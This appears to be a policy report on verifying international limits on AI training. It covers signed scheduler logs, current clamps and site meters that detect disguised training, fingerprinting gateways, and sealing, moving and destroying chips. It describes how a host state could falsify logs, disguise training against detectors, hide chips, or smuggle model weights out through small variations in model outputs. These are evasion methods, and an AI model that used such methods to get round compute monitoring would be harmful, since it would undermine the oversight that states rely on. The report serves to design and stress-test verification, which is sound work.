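For a log with a million entries of 16 fields each, the host can open one field by supplying 24 neighboring fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte. The host can reveal a job's chips and times while keeping its file paths secret. If a dispute arises months later, the host can open another field of the same entry, and inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed it since.

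Inspectors would do better to draw a server and an hour at random, then ask for the log entry that covers them, than to draw entries at random. In a log like the one at Kalos, about 55 of 59 draws by server and hour would lead to pretraining jobs, compared with an expected two of 59 draws by entry. Drawing by server and hour can also expose missing entries. If a server was busy at the chosen hour and the host has no entry for it, the log is incomplete.

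A commitment cannot detect a log that was false when the host wrote it. If an operator records a forbidden training run as serving, the false entry will match its fingerprint at every later check. An administrator can also start a program directly on a server without using the scheduler, which leaves no log entry. However, the host must choose its false story that same night, before it knows what other evidence inspectors will have, and cannot change it afterward.

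Scher suggests a similar signed record for an organization's software code. He considers recordkeeping easier for companies to accept than full-time auditors, but weaker as evidence.

### Records that can expose a false log

Baker and colleagues propose checking whether a data center's declared uses add up to a total estimated from sensors. Their method relies on measurements that the host's scheduler does not produce. Power readings are the obvious way to test idle time, since an idle chip at Acme drew about 60 watts and some busy ones drew over 400. Researchers are collecting power readings matched to known jobs, as in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026). Network traffic can show whether servers that supposedly ran separate jobs were exchanging data.

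Maintenance records are less obvious but may be just as useful. The *InfiniteHBD Trace*, a published record of server faults, gives the start, end and type of each fault, with a code in place of the server's name. Inspectors could compare a record like this with the scheduler log to check that no server ran a job while it was out of service. They could also check that any server the host declared broken for a month has a recorded fault that explains the outage.

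The pattern of faults may also indicate the type of work. At Kalos, the laboratory recorded no GPU or NVLink failures in evaluation jobs, while both kinds interrupted pretraining. If a hall at the example site supposedly ran only evaluations but replaced chips as fast as the training halls, inspectors would have reason to look closer. A month-long run on 16,384 chips with no failures would also be suspicious, because someone inventing a log might forget to include them. One laboratory's experience is not enough to set a threshold, so inspectors should use these signs to ask questions, not to reach a finding.

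The host may resist handing over these records. The operator of the 504-chip cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* said it could not release its chip-utilization data or its records of automatic retries and servers taken out of use, citing contracts and confidentiality. Inspectors would want those records to check idle time and repairs. They could compare them with the log in an evidence room, without taking copies. But the host writes its own maintenance records and could falsify them to match the log. Meters under joint seal and a supplier's list of replacement parts would be stronger evidence, because the host could not falsify them without deceiving or recruiting someone else.

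### Capacity sold to customers

A cloud company may not know what its chips are doing. If a customer rented one hall of the example site for a month and ran its own scheduler there, the operator's log might contain a single entry, for 8,192 chips over 720 hours. The detailed job log would belong to the customer.

For such cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, which measure how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer. The provider would collect its allocation logs and bills, calculate operations with the formula, and check that each customer's jobs matched the chip-hours on the bill. If it could not measure how efficiently the customer used the chips, it would assume a standard rate or estimate one from power use. It would report the totals twice a year. At the speed assumed above, the customer in the rented hall would have performed at most 8.5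 × 10²⁴ operations.

Bills are a useful check in an ordinary market because the customer will object to paying for chips it never used, and the provider wants payment for all the chips the customer did use. But a state could get both to agree on a false figure, or could be the customer itself. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and acknowledge that companies could falsify records.

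The audits would show how much computing a customer received, but not whether it trained a model. Avellar and Grunewald would also have auditors compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. Auditors would have reason to question a small biology laboratory that suddenly rented thousands of chips, for example. Avellar and Grunewald expect sophisticated buyers to evade this check by using front companies.

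A customer could also stay below a limit by dividing its work among several providers. To catch this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Redaction makes this harder because a customer with a different code at each provider will look like several small customers. The providers could agree on one code for each company, but then anyone who knew how to produce the codes could test names against them. An independent body could hold the key, match the records, and tell inspectors only when a customer's combined total exceeded the limit. It would still miss a customer that used a different front company at each provider.

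Provisioning audits have become more relevant since Avellar and Grunewald proposed them. When they wrote, US export rules did not directly cover cloud access. The November 2026 rule covers it through chip suppliers, who could use the audits to check the data centers they sell to. That would give providers and auditors some practice with the audits before any treaty required them.

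## Measuring what kind of work the chips are doing

If the scheduler log records that a hall spent the week serving customers, inspectors need to check this against evidence that doesn't come from the host's software. Reading the code or data would show what the chips were doing, but it would also expose what the host most wants to protect. Researchers have therefore tried to identify types of work from the electricity they use. Others have designed devices that fingerprint the data entering and leaving a site, so that inspectors can check a sample later. By late 2026, researchers had tested the electrical methods on real chips, one at a time, while the network devices were still designs and software simulations.

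Chips already report their own power use and activity. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), these reports are enough to recognize training reliably if the operator is honest. But the operator's software relays the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones from permitted work. An instrument outside the chip avoids this problem.

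### A clamp on a power cable

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such an instrument, a Rogowski coil, on one Nvidia H200. The coil is a loop that clamps around a cable and uses the cable's magnetic field to sense changes in the current. Kimpson put it on the chip's auxiliary power supply and took 199,808 readings a second.

The recordings cover 62 runs and 23.4 hours. The declared work was idling and serving a language model. Kimpson recorded the two phases of serving separately because reading a prompt loads the chip differently from generating an answer. The prohibited work was training, run openly in some recordings and disguised in five ways in others. Some recordings were of non-AI computations. The model had 168 million parameters, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 2,400 times as many.

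One way to recognize training is to give software labeled examples of permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson mainly tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described, which needs recordings only of the declared work. These recordings are called the reference. The test works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, such as how much of the variation falls in a given range of frequencies.
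2. An algorithm learns what windows of declared work look like and gives every new window a score for how unusual it is.
3. A separate set of recordings of declared work fixes the threshold, at the score that 5% of those windows exceed.
4. During continuous monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row that don't.

The test flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including the disguised ones, although the algorithm had never seen an example of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

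Kimpson also ran the test continuously over a day of recordings in which 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted declared serving. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though Kimpson counted as detected 47 cases in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. The monitor raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

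That is a good result for one chip, but it would be unworkable at a large site. If every chip at the example site produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,800 an hour (24,576 ÷ 8.8). Clamps on only the 59 sampled servers, with eight chips each, would still produce about 54 an hour. The true rate could also be much higher, because the chip was serving for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours and idle for the rest. But a training run that matters lasts for days, so inspectors don't need to detect it within three seconds and could ignore any alarm shorter than, say, ten minutes. Kimpson did not test a threshold that long.

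An alarm means only that the chip is doing something that doesn't resemble the reference. Even undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation.

### When the reference is wrong

The reference has to come from the host's own chips while the host controls what they do, so Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or false.

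If the reference contained only the generation of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. The failure was worse when idling was missing from the recordings used to fit the algorithm but present in those used to set the threshold. The idle windows looked so unusual that they pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

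If the chips were training a model during the reference recordings, the monitor could likewise miss later training without any sign that it had failed. In some tests, a small amount of training during the recordings was enough to cause this. Every later check depends on the first, as with the initialization problem in the warhead exercises.

Inspectors can test whether a monitor detects training by asking the host to run some openly. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's openly run training, while the one with the misplaced threshold flagged 0.17%. This control does not catch every fault, though. In another test, a monitor with a corrupted reference still flagged more than 99% of open training but missed one of the disguised runs entirely. The control runs therefore need to resemble the hidden work inspectors are worried about.

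Inspectors would also have to make the recordings over several days, because a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation on other days. Kimpson's full reference used less than an hour and a half of recordings, so a team could collect a similar amount during a visit of a few days. However, an operator serving many models under changing loads would have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the task grows.

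Even with a good reference, the lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold of 0.629. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state would adapt its own.

### Recognizing training without a reference

Gargiulo and Kulp used the same model of chip and a similar coil, but trained their software on labeled examples. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second, covering 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the labeled examples.

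They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, which Kimpson had not tried, it detected 48% to 88%, and an extra rule designed for that disguise raised this to at least 98%. In the examples they give, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

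A detector like this would suit inspectors better, because they could prepare it at home and would not depend on the host for a reference. But it may not work on a different installation. Kimpson tried the two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the best-hidden run. Both failed without warning. For now, it seems hard for inspectors to avoid depending on the host's chips.

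When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from about 97% to 95%. The host could reasonably insist on the slower instrument, since faster sampling adds little accuracy and might reveal other information.

### One meter for a whole site

A clamp on every chip would be a large installation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on a facility's whole power supply could detect training instead. In training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Serving lacks this steady rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

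The rhythm drifts when a component slows down or the chips get hotter, so looking for one fixed frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

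Only one of eight ways to disguise the rhythm defeated the method, and only in an extreme form. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At that rate, a 30-day run would take between 58 and 110 days on the same chips, giving the meter more time to detect it.

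All the power data came from a simulation, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the recordings from real chips. The simulation gave 90% of the facility's peak power to the workload in question, which at the example site would mean a run on about 22,000 chips. A run on 1,000 would be much harder to find. The main results also assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the rhythm, but operators have a legitimate reason to smooth it because large swings in power cause trouble for the grid. Non-AI work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

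For identifying the type of workload, how often a meter takes readings matters more than how much power it measures. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a steady draw of 10 MW, about that of one hall at the example site, does not by itself identify a building as an AI facility. The 15-minute averages that inspectors could use to look for hidden servers would erase the once-a-second rhythm. A meter for workload type therefore needs to be negotiated separately, even if it is attached to the same cable. At two readings a second, it would still be 500 times slower than the meters that worry Harack and colleagues.

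None of this shows how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same three researchers measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 uses per arithmetic operation. It varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. The same amount of energy can therefore power very different amounts of computing.

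They calculated the largest hidden computation that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format. The hidden work can use only the energy that an honest account of the declared work could still explain, and only the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the chip runs some formats faster than the declared one. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule they constructed could hide at least 0.41. The upper limit fell to 0.059 if inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. At the example site, that fraction would equal the work of about 1,450 chips, so even the best case could leave room for a secret run on 1,000.

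### Fingerprinting what crosses the boundary

Power measurements can suggest that a hall is serving, but they can't confirm which model it is serving or what the model produced. Rerunning the work could. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would make this possible without showing inspectors any of the data. Together with *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that builds on the gateway, it would work roughly like this:

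1. Everything that enters or leaves the cluster passes through the gateway, which computes cryptographic fingerprints of the contents and sends only these to the inspectors.
2. The host keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The host brings the matching data to a checking facility at its own site, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
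5. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the fingerprints, put the customer's request through the declared model again, and compare the answers.
6. If everything agrees, the facility releases little more than a confirmation. If not, it can identify the fingerprints of the suspicious data.

With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding false reporting that affected one record in 1,000. The fingerprints are also harder to falsify than a scheduler log because they come from the traffic itself, and any false account would have to be consistent with that traffic.

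The gateway would not see the data that chips exchange inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent secret training, but say it makes the results hard to get out. The design therefore works best for halls that only serve models. According to the system overview, the boundary might have to enclose the whole training cluster to verify declared training, or the host would have to accept devices on its internal networks, which carry far more data.

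### A checking room that neither side has to trust

Each side would suspect a gateway or computer that the other had built, and testing it might not remove the suspicion. The system overview cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The overview proposes that neither side should have to rely on the other's processors.

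The main tool is a passive splitter, a piece of fused glass fiber that sends identical copies of a light signal in two directions. The inspectors' equipment computes the fingerprints, and the host uses a splitter to monitor what that equipment sends out. The host can recompute each fingerprint from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that nothing else was sent. The host also retransmits the fingerprints on its own schedule, so the inspectors' equipment cannot hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that the host did not alter the fingerprints. Both sides have to examine the glass parts, but these contain no software or logic.

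The checking room would hold at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains, one trusted by the host, one by the visiting side and one by a third party. All the clusters would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed.

Even a disagreement between the computers could leak information, because a malicious computer could fail on purpose to signal a single yes or no about the data it had seen. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The room would need stricter protection than the data halls, because the visiting side's computer would handle model weights and customer data there.

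The host could also try to abuse the system by hiding information in the answers it sends to customers. Rerunning a request doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If the example site produced 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the rate they assume, the host could smuggle out 4.9 megabits a second. At that speed, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which is 810 gigabytes, would take about 15 days. Making reruns exactly reproducible would remove the need for this tolerance. A proof of concept exists for a small model, but it is not yet efficient.

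So far, Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that remove hidden signals from network traffic at full speed, and stock exchanges already copy and timestamp their traffic for auditors. A small team might therefore build a first hardware version in a few months, as Cankaya and colleagues expect. The checking room is further off, and the overview leaves open basic questions, such as how to install the computers securely and power them. The scheme also fails if the cluster has any other substantial way to communicate with the outside world.

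### Proving an answer with mathematics

A cryptographic proof could make the checking room unnecessary. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The overhead per chip was about 72x relative to ordinary serving, and 94x at the heaviest load. One Nvidia H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second, and a proof for 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds to check.

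Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but proving a sample would not. At this speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 replies of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. There may also be commercial demand for such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary, describes proving which version of a model is running as both feasible and useful to customers.

Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code match exactly, so someone would have to check that they do before a treaty relied on them. More importantly for identifying the type of workload, a proof covers only the replies that the host discloses and does not show what the other chips were doing at the time.

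### Choosing and certifying the instruments

All these instruments except the cryptographic proof collect more than inspectors need, so the host would want an information barrier between the raw data and the inspectors.

| Instrument | What its raw data could reveal | What inspectors would see | Visit or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp on a chip's supply | The model's design, and possibly its weights or users' text | An alarm if the work does not match the reference | A visit for the reference and spot checks; permanent for monitoring |
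| Meter on a hall or site | Length of training steps, pauses, how busy the site is | Training rhythm present or absent, by hall and day | Permanent, though five minutes can give a first reading |
| Gateway and checking room | Everything that crosses the boundary, often in readable form | Fingerprints and a verdict | Permanent |
| Cryptographic proof | Only what the two sides agree to make public | The proof and the facts it covers | Neither; it runs on the host's own chips |

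The clamp may pose a security risk, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per reading, one clamp would collect about 35 gigabytes a day. A sealed box beside the server could analyze each five-second window, delete it, and send on only the alarms. Kimpson's experiment did not include such a box. The host might also object to a list of exact alarm times, which would show when the work changed, and could ask for a daily total instead.

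If the host supplied the box, the host could build one that never raised an alarm, while a box from the visiting side might secretly store the readings. The two sides could design the box together, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector. Or they could use the checking room's approach and connect the same coil to two boxes, one from each side. If the boxes disagreed, both sides would know something was wrong. The visiting side's box would stay at the site permanently, because the host could not be sure its memory was empty.

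Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an auditor's probe would need its own regulation and protection against tampering. Certification would have to cover the whole chain from the coil to the alarm, tested with known work running on the chip, because the detector can fail even when the coil's electrical readings are perfectly accurate. The certification would also expire quickly, because inspectors would need to repeat the control runs, and probably extend the reference, whenever the host introduced a new model or a new type of chip.

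The gateway needs the most preparation because it can fingerprint only the traffic that passes after it is installed. It also does much more than inspectors need to apply a label such as "serving". The system overview argues that such labels are too coarse for rules about which models a host may run or what it may use them for, which is a good reason to install a gateway if an agreement contains such rules. If the agreement limits only training, a meter on each hall is much less of a burden on the host, provided that it works as well on real buildings as in simulation.

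During a visit of a few days, inspectors could witness the reference recordings, run the controls and check the seals on the meters. They could also compare live readings with the log entries for the same hours. But a host that knew they were coming could postpone its forbidden training until they left. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authorities would probably need continuous monitoring at the site to catch this.

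## Confirming that chips are switched off, moved or destroyed

Inspectors who can't tell what a hall of AI chips is doing could ask the host to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust chip monitoring. They would power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check. The host would lose the benefit of running its existing models, which Barnett expects would make restraint a much greater sacrifice. However, the inspectors' task would be simpler, and the host would have fewer secrets to protect during the inspection.

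*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and create an international agency to enforce the ban. States would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Permitted work could continue there, but if the agency could not get enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the host would have to power them off. Continual checks, by inspectors or another method the agency approved, would then confirm that the chips stayed off. The treaty also has rules for moving and destroying chips.

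Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies more on moving chips. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would relocate almost all their AI chips to licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each country's auditors would visit the other's sites to confirm that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Auditors at chip factories would confirm that new chips went only to those sites.

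The chips at the whitesites would keep working. Later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, they would carry cryptographic software that let either country halt them at any time. Inspectors would still need to test whether a halted chip had stopped, and each country would worry that the other might halt its chips during a crisis. Padlocking a circuit breaker is a cruder way to keep chips switched off, but neither country can operate a padlock from abroad.

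### Switching off a hall

Suppose the host of the example site agrees to shut down one of its three halls, which holds 1,024 servers and 8,192 chips. The inspectors should do most of their work before the power goes off, because a switched-off server looks much like the replicas in the Super Micro case. They would count the servers, choose a random sample, and check the identity and function of each sampled server.

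The inspectors could also use the shutdown as a test. If the host first ran every server at full load and then disconnected the racks in 16 blocks of 32 racks, the hall's power draw should fall by about 640 kW each time (64 servers at 10 kW each). A block of non-working replicas would produce no fall. A few replicas among real servers might escape notice, and electric heaters could imitate the load, so the inspectors would still need the sample.

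Idle chips still draw power. They drew about 60 watts each at the Acme data center, and at that rate the hall's chips would use about 0.5 MW. Even after shutdown, a server usually keeps a small controller running so that staff can restart it remotely. If each controller drew 20 watts (an assumed figure), the hall would use about 20 kW, as much as two working servers. The host should therefore unplug every server, so that inspectors can treat any power reaching the racks as a warning.

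A meter built for 10 MW may not register a single 10 kW server. A better method would be to open and seal the main breakers and run the lights and fire alarms from a small separate supply with its own meter. Before sealing the breakers, the inspectors would trace the other ways power could enter the hall, including batteries and generators.

They would then seal the breakers, the doors and the cable openings in the walls, and leave cameras in the aisles. They would use both seals and cameras because either can fail. In the Norwegian warhead exercise, some seals peeled off painted walls, and a camera can break or lose power. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also does not rely on seals alone to protect against tampering. Satellites provide a check that the host does not control. If the hall is switched off, its cooling equipment should be cold, although this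 check works less well if the hall shares that equipment with two others that are still running. The draft treaty would forbid states from deliberately concealing things from each other's satellites.

If the cameras went down for a day, the inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge and have to test a new sample of servers. The host would need to reconnect those servers to power briefly for the test.

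### Why a dark hall is easier to inspect

In a running hall, the host must worry about screens, network traffic, and instruments that could pick up signals from the chips. Once the hall is off, there is no computation to measure. Inspectors can bring in detectors that the host would otherwise refuse, open servers without interrupting anyone's work, and stay in the aisles for as long as they like. The cameras can record continuously because they show only dark racks and anyone who enters.

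A data center can still hold secrets after its chips are switched off. Memory chips can hold readable traces for a short time after losing power, so the host should wait before letting anyone near them. Server drives keep their data indefinitely, so the host should remove them or lock them away. The host may also want to cover an unusual cooling system or network layout. A note to Article VII of the draft treaty says that states will want to keep military secrets and user data from the inspectors, and calls for narrow methods where possible.

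Inspectors verifying a shutdown also don't need the reference recordings and workload detectors that they would need in a running hall. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* suggests that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately, perhaps under arrangements like those of the START treaty. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the political will. Practicing on one idle hall would be a fairly cheap way to begin.

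### How quickly a sealed hall could restart

Seals show that someone has opened a hall, but they barely delay a state willing to break them. The times below assume 20 technicians and exclude restarting the cooling and fixing whatever fails.

| How the host disables the hall | Work needed to restart it | Time for 20 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Opens and locks the main breakers | Cut the locks and close the breakers | Under an hour |
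| Unplugs every server | 5 minutes per server | About 4 hours |
| Stores the servers' power supplies elsewhere | 15 minutes per server, plus transport | About 13 hours, plus transport |
| Stores the boards that hold the AI chips elsewhere | 1 hour per server, plus transport | About 51 hours, plus transport |

A host could secretly buy spare power supplies, since they are ordinary parts. Spare AI chips would be much harder to get under a treaty that tracked them, so storing the chip boards separately would give more protection. But removing 1,024 boards would take time and probably damage some of them.

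Whether a delay of hours or days matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At the speed assumed for the scheduler logs (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip), the hall would need about 135 days to repeat Meta's largest Llama 3 run. It would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days. The treaty sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which the hall would reach in about eight and a half hours.

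Monthly visits would therefore be too infrequent, because inspectors would find the broken seals only after the host already had the model. Barnett thinks it may be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy of a trained model is gone, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

The seals, cameras and meters would need to report much more often, perhaps by sending a signed message every hour that showed only whether anything had changed. The host could read each message before it left the site. A missing message would have to count as an alarm.

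Inspectors would also have to respond to a restart in time. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours. In that time, the restarted hall could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is well below the main limit but above the limit for existing models. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to live near the site.

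### Moving chips past a gate

The best precedent for checking chips that are being moved is a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the SS-20. Votkinsk had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, so the Soviet Union could have shipped banned missiles as permitted ones.

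Up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk factory and watched its gates from July 1988 to May 2001, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans did not need to enter the production halls. They could ignore any vehicle too small to carry the banned missile, look inside a few missile canisters a year, and X-ray part of each canister to tell the banned missile from the permitted one. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the X-ray machine should operate, the Soviet side shipped several missiles without a scan. The two governments settled the dispute, and Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until 2009.

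Gate monitoring worked well there because a missile stage is too large for a person to hide, but an AI chip fits in a bag. Inspectors at a data center would have to search people and parcels as well as trucks, which chemical weapons inspectors are not allowed to do. The draft treaty does let officials who are waiting to enter a suspected site inspect people leaving it.

While running, the example site would also send out about two broken chips a week at the replacement rate used earlier, and each would need an explanation. Nothing needs to leave a sealed hall, so its guards can treat anything that leaves as a possible violation.

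The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and gives the agency a chance to watch. If the host of the example site moved one hall to a new building, the transfer might work like this:

1. The host lists the serial numbers, the destination and the moving date.
2. Inspectors compare every server with the list and test a random sample while the servers still have power.
3. Both sides seal each truck. At 40 servers a truck, the move takes 26 truckloads.
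4. At the new building, inspectors check the seals and the list again, then reconnect and test a fresh random sample.
5. They keep watching the exits at both buildings until the two counts agree.

The second sample matters because a host that knew which servers the inspectors had tested could replace some of the others on the way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, each truck would carry about $10 million worth of chips, so the host would have a good reason to keep the route secret. The host could put a sealed location recorder in each truck and let inspectors read it only if the truck arrived late or with a broken seal.

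The draft treaty has a weaker rule for emergencies, when a host may move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. A dishonest host could invent a fire or a security threat to justify a move. After an emergency move, inspectors should test many more of the chips on arrival, because they would have no seals or departure check to rely on.

### Destroying chips

Destroying the chips removes the need to guard a hall for years, but any mistake is permanent. If the host destroys replicas and keeps the real chips, inspectors won't be able to tell by visiting the scrap heap later.

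Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years while inspectors watched. Crews burned, blew up, crushed or cut up the missiles, and in some cases launched them. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, so the other side could watch the destruction without seeing the most sensitive parts. The owner of an AI server could likewise remove its drives before destroying it.

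Under START, a side eliminating a missile silo had to blow it up or dig it out, then leave the site visible to the other side's satellites for 90 days. Satellite images could not confirm that a pile of shredded material had been AI chips, so inspectors would have to be present when the chips were destroyed. Inspectors also had to be present for the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which was finished in 2023. They monitored the process with cameras and instruments on the equipment, took samples to confirm what the containers held, and compared the quantities going in with the quantities destroyed.

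The equivalent for chips would be to test each server, remove and weigh its eight chip boards or modules, and shred them in the same room, keeping them in sight throughout. The team could then weigh the scraps. At 20 minutes a server, testing the whole hall would take one pair of inspectors 341 hours, or four pairs about 85 hours.

Inspectors could test a sample instead, but then the host might get away with a small fraud. If 1% of the servers were replicas, a sample of 59 would more often than not miss them all, and the host would keep about 80 real chips that had been recorded as destroyed under the treaty. That may be tolerable for one hall, but the same rate of fraud across a million chips would hide 10,000.

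The draft treaty usefully counts a broken chip as working until the agency certifies its destruction, so a host can't remove a chip from the total merely by declaring it faulty. The treaty also bans salvaging components without the agency's permission, but it leaves the method of destruction to an unwritten annex.

Companies already pay contractors to destroy old computer equipment, and the contractors issue certificates that often list serial numbers. The usual American guide, from the standards institute NIST, explains how to make data unrecoverable. It allows a company to erase a drive and use it again, whereas a treaty would need to prevent an AI chip from being reused. An inspector who accepts a certificate also has to trust a contractor that the owner chose and labels that somebody may have moved from one device to another.

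The strictest shredding standards would still be useful. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state storage to be reduced to pieces no larger than about 2 mm across. The main processor in an H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters, so a shredder that met this standard would cut it into roughly 200 pieces, which nobody could put back together. But fragments that small don't show whether the chip had worked, so it has to be tested before it is shredded. A certificate for a destroyed drive doesn't rule out that the owner has another copy of the model that was on it.

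### Hidden chips and the cost of staying off

Even a perfectly sealed hall gives inspectors no evidence about chips that the host never declared. According to the commentary on Article V of the draft treaty, intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s. The commentary describes detection as uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips and quite difficult for those with fewer than 100. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, putting the figure for a workable search at about 50,000.

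Small sites matter because the treaty's limits are low. On the commentary's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,600 H100s would take about a week and draw roughly 2 MW, which is not unusual for an ordinary data center.

A host could also hide chips while it was supposed to be gathering them. The commentary considers a staged approach in which the largest data centers come under monitoring within ten days and smaller ones follow. This would suit the inspectors' limited capacity but give states more time to hide chips. Barnett adds that states might stockpile chips before an agreement starts, or refuse to include those at military sites.

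The draft treaty's remedy is a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, whereas a host may have five days under the chemical weapons rules. A majority of the agency's executive council would have to approve each inspection, and no country would face more than 20 a year unless the council raised the limit. Twenty inspections a year might be enough to follow up good intelligence, but not to search thousands of buildings.

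According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes that the two countries could track 98.5% of existing chips and that a cheating state might hide the rest. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If a country had two million chips (an invented figure), the hidden 1.5% would be 30,000 chips, more than the whole example site holds. The estimate of more than a decade depends on how fast AI research lets a small number of chips do more, which inspectors at the declared sites can't measure.

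In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the two states would still have to trust the inspectors, their equipment and each other's initial declarations. He says the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection as not started or not on track. Switching chips off answers part of this objection because inspectors would no longer need rules for classifying workloads, but they would still need a reliable initial declaration.

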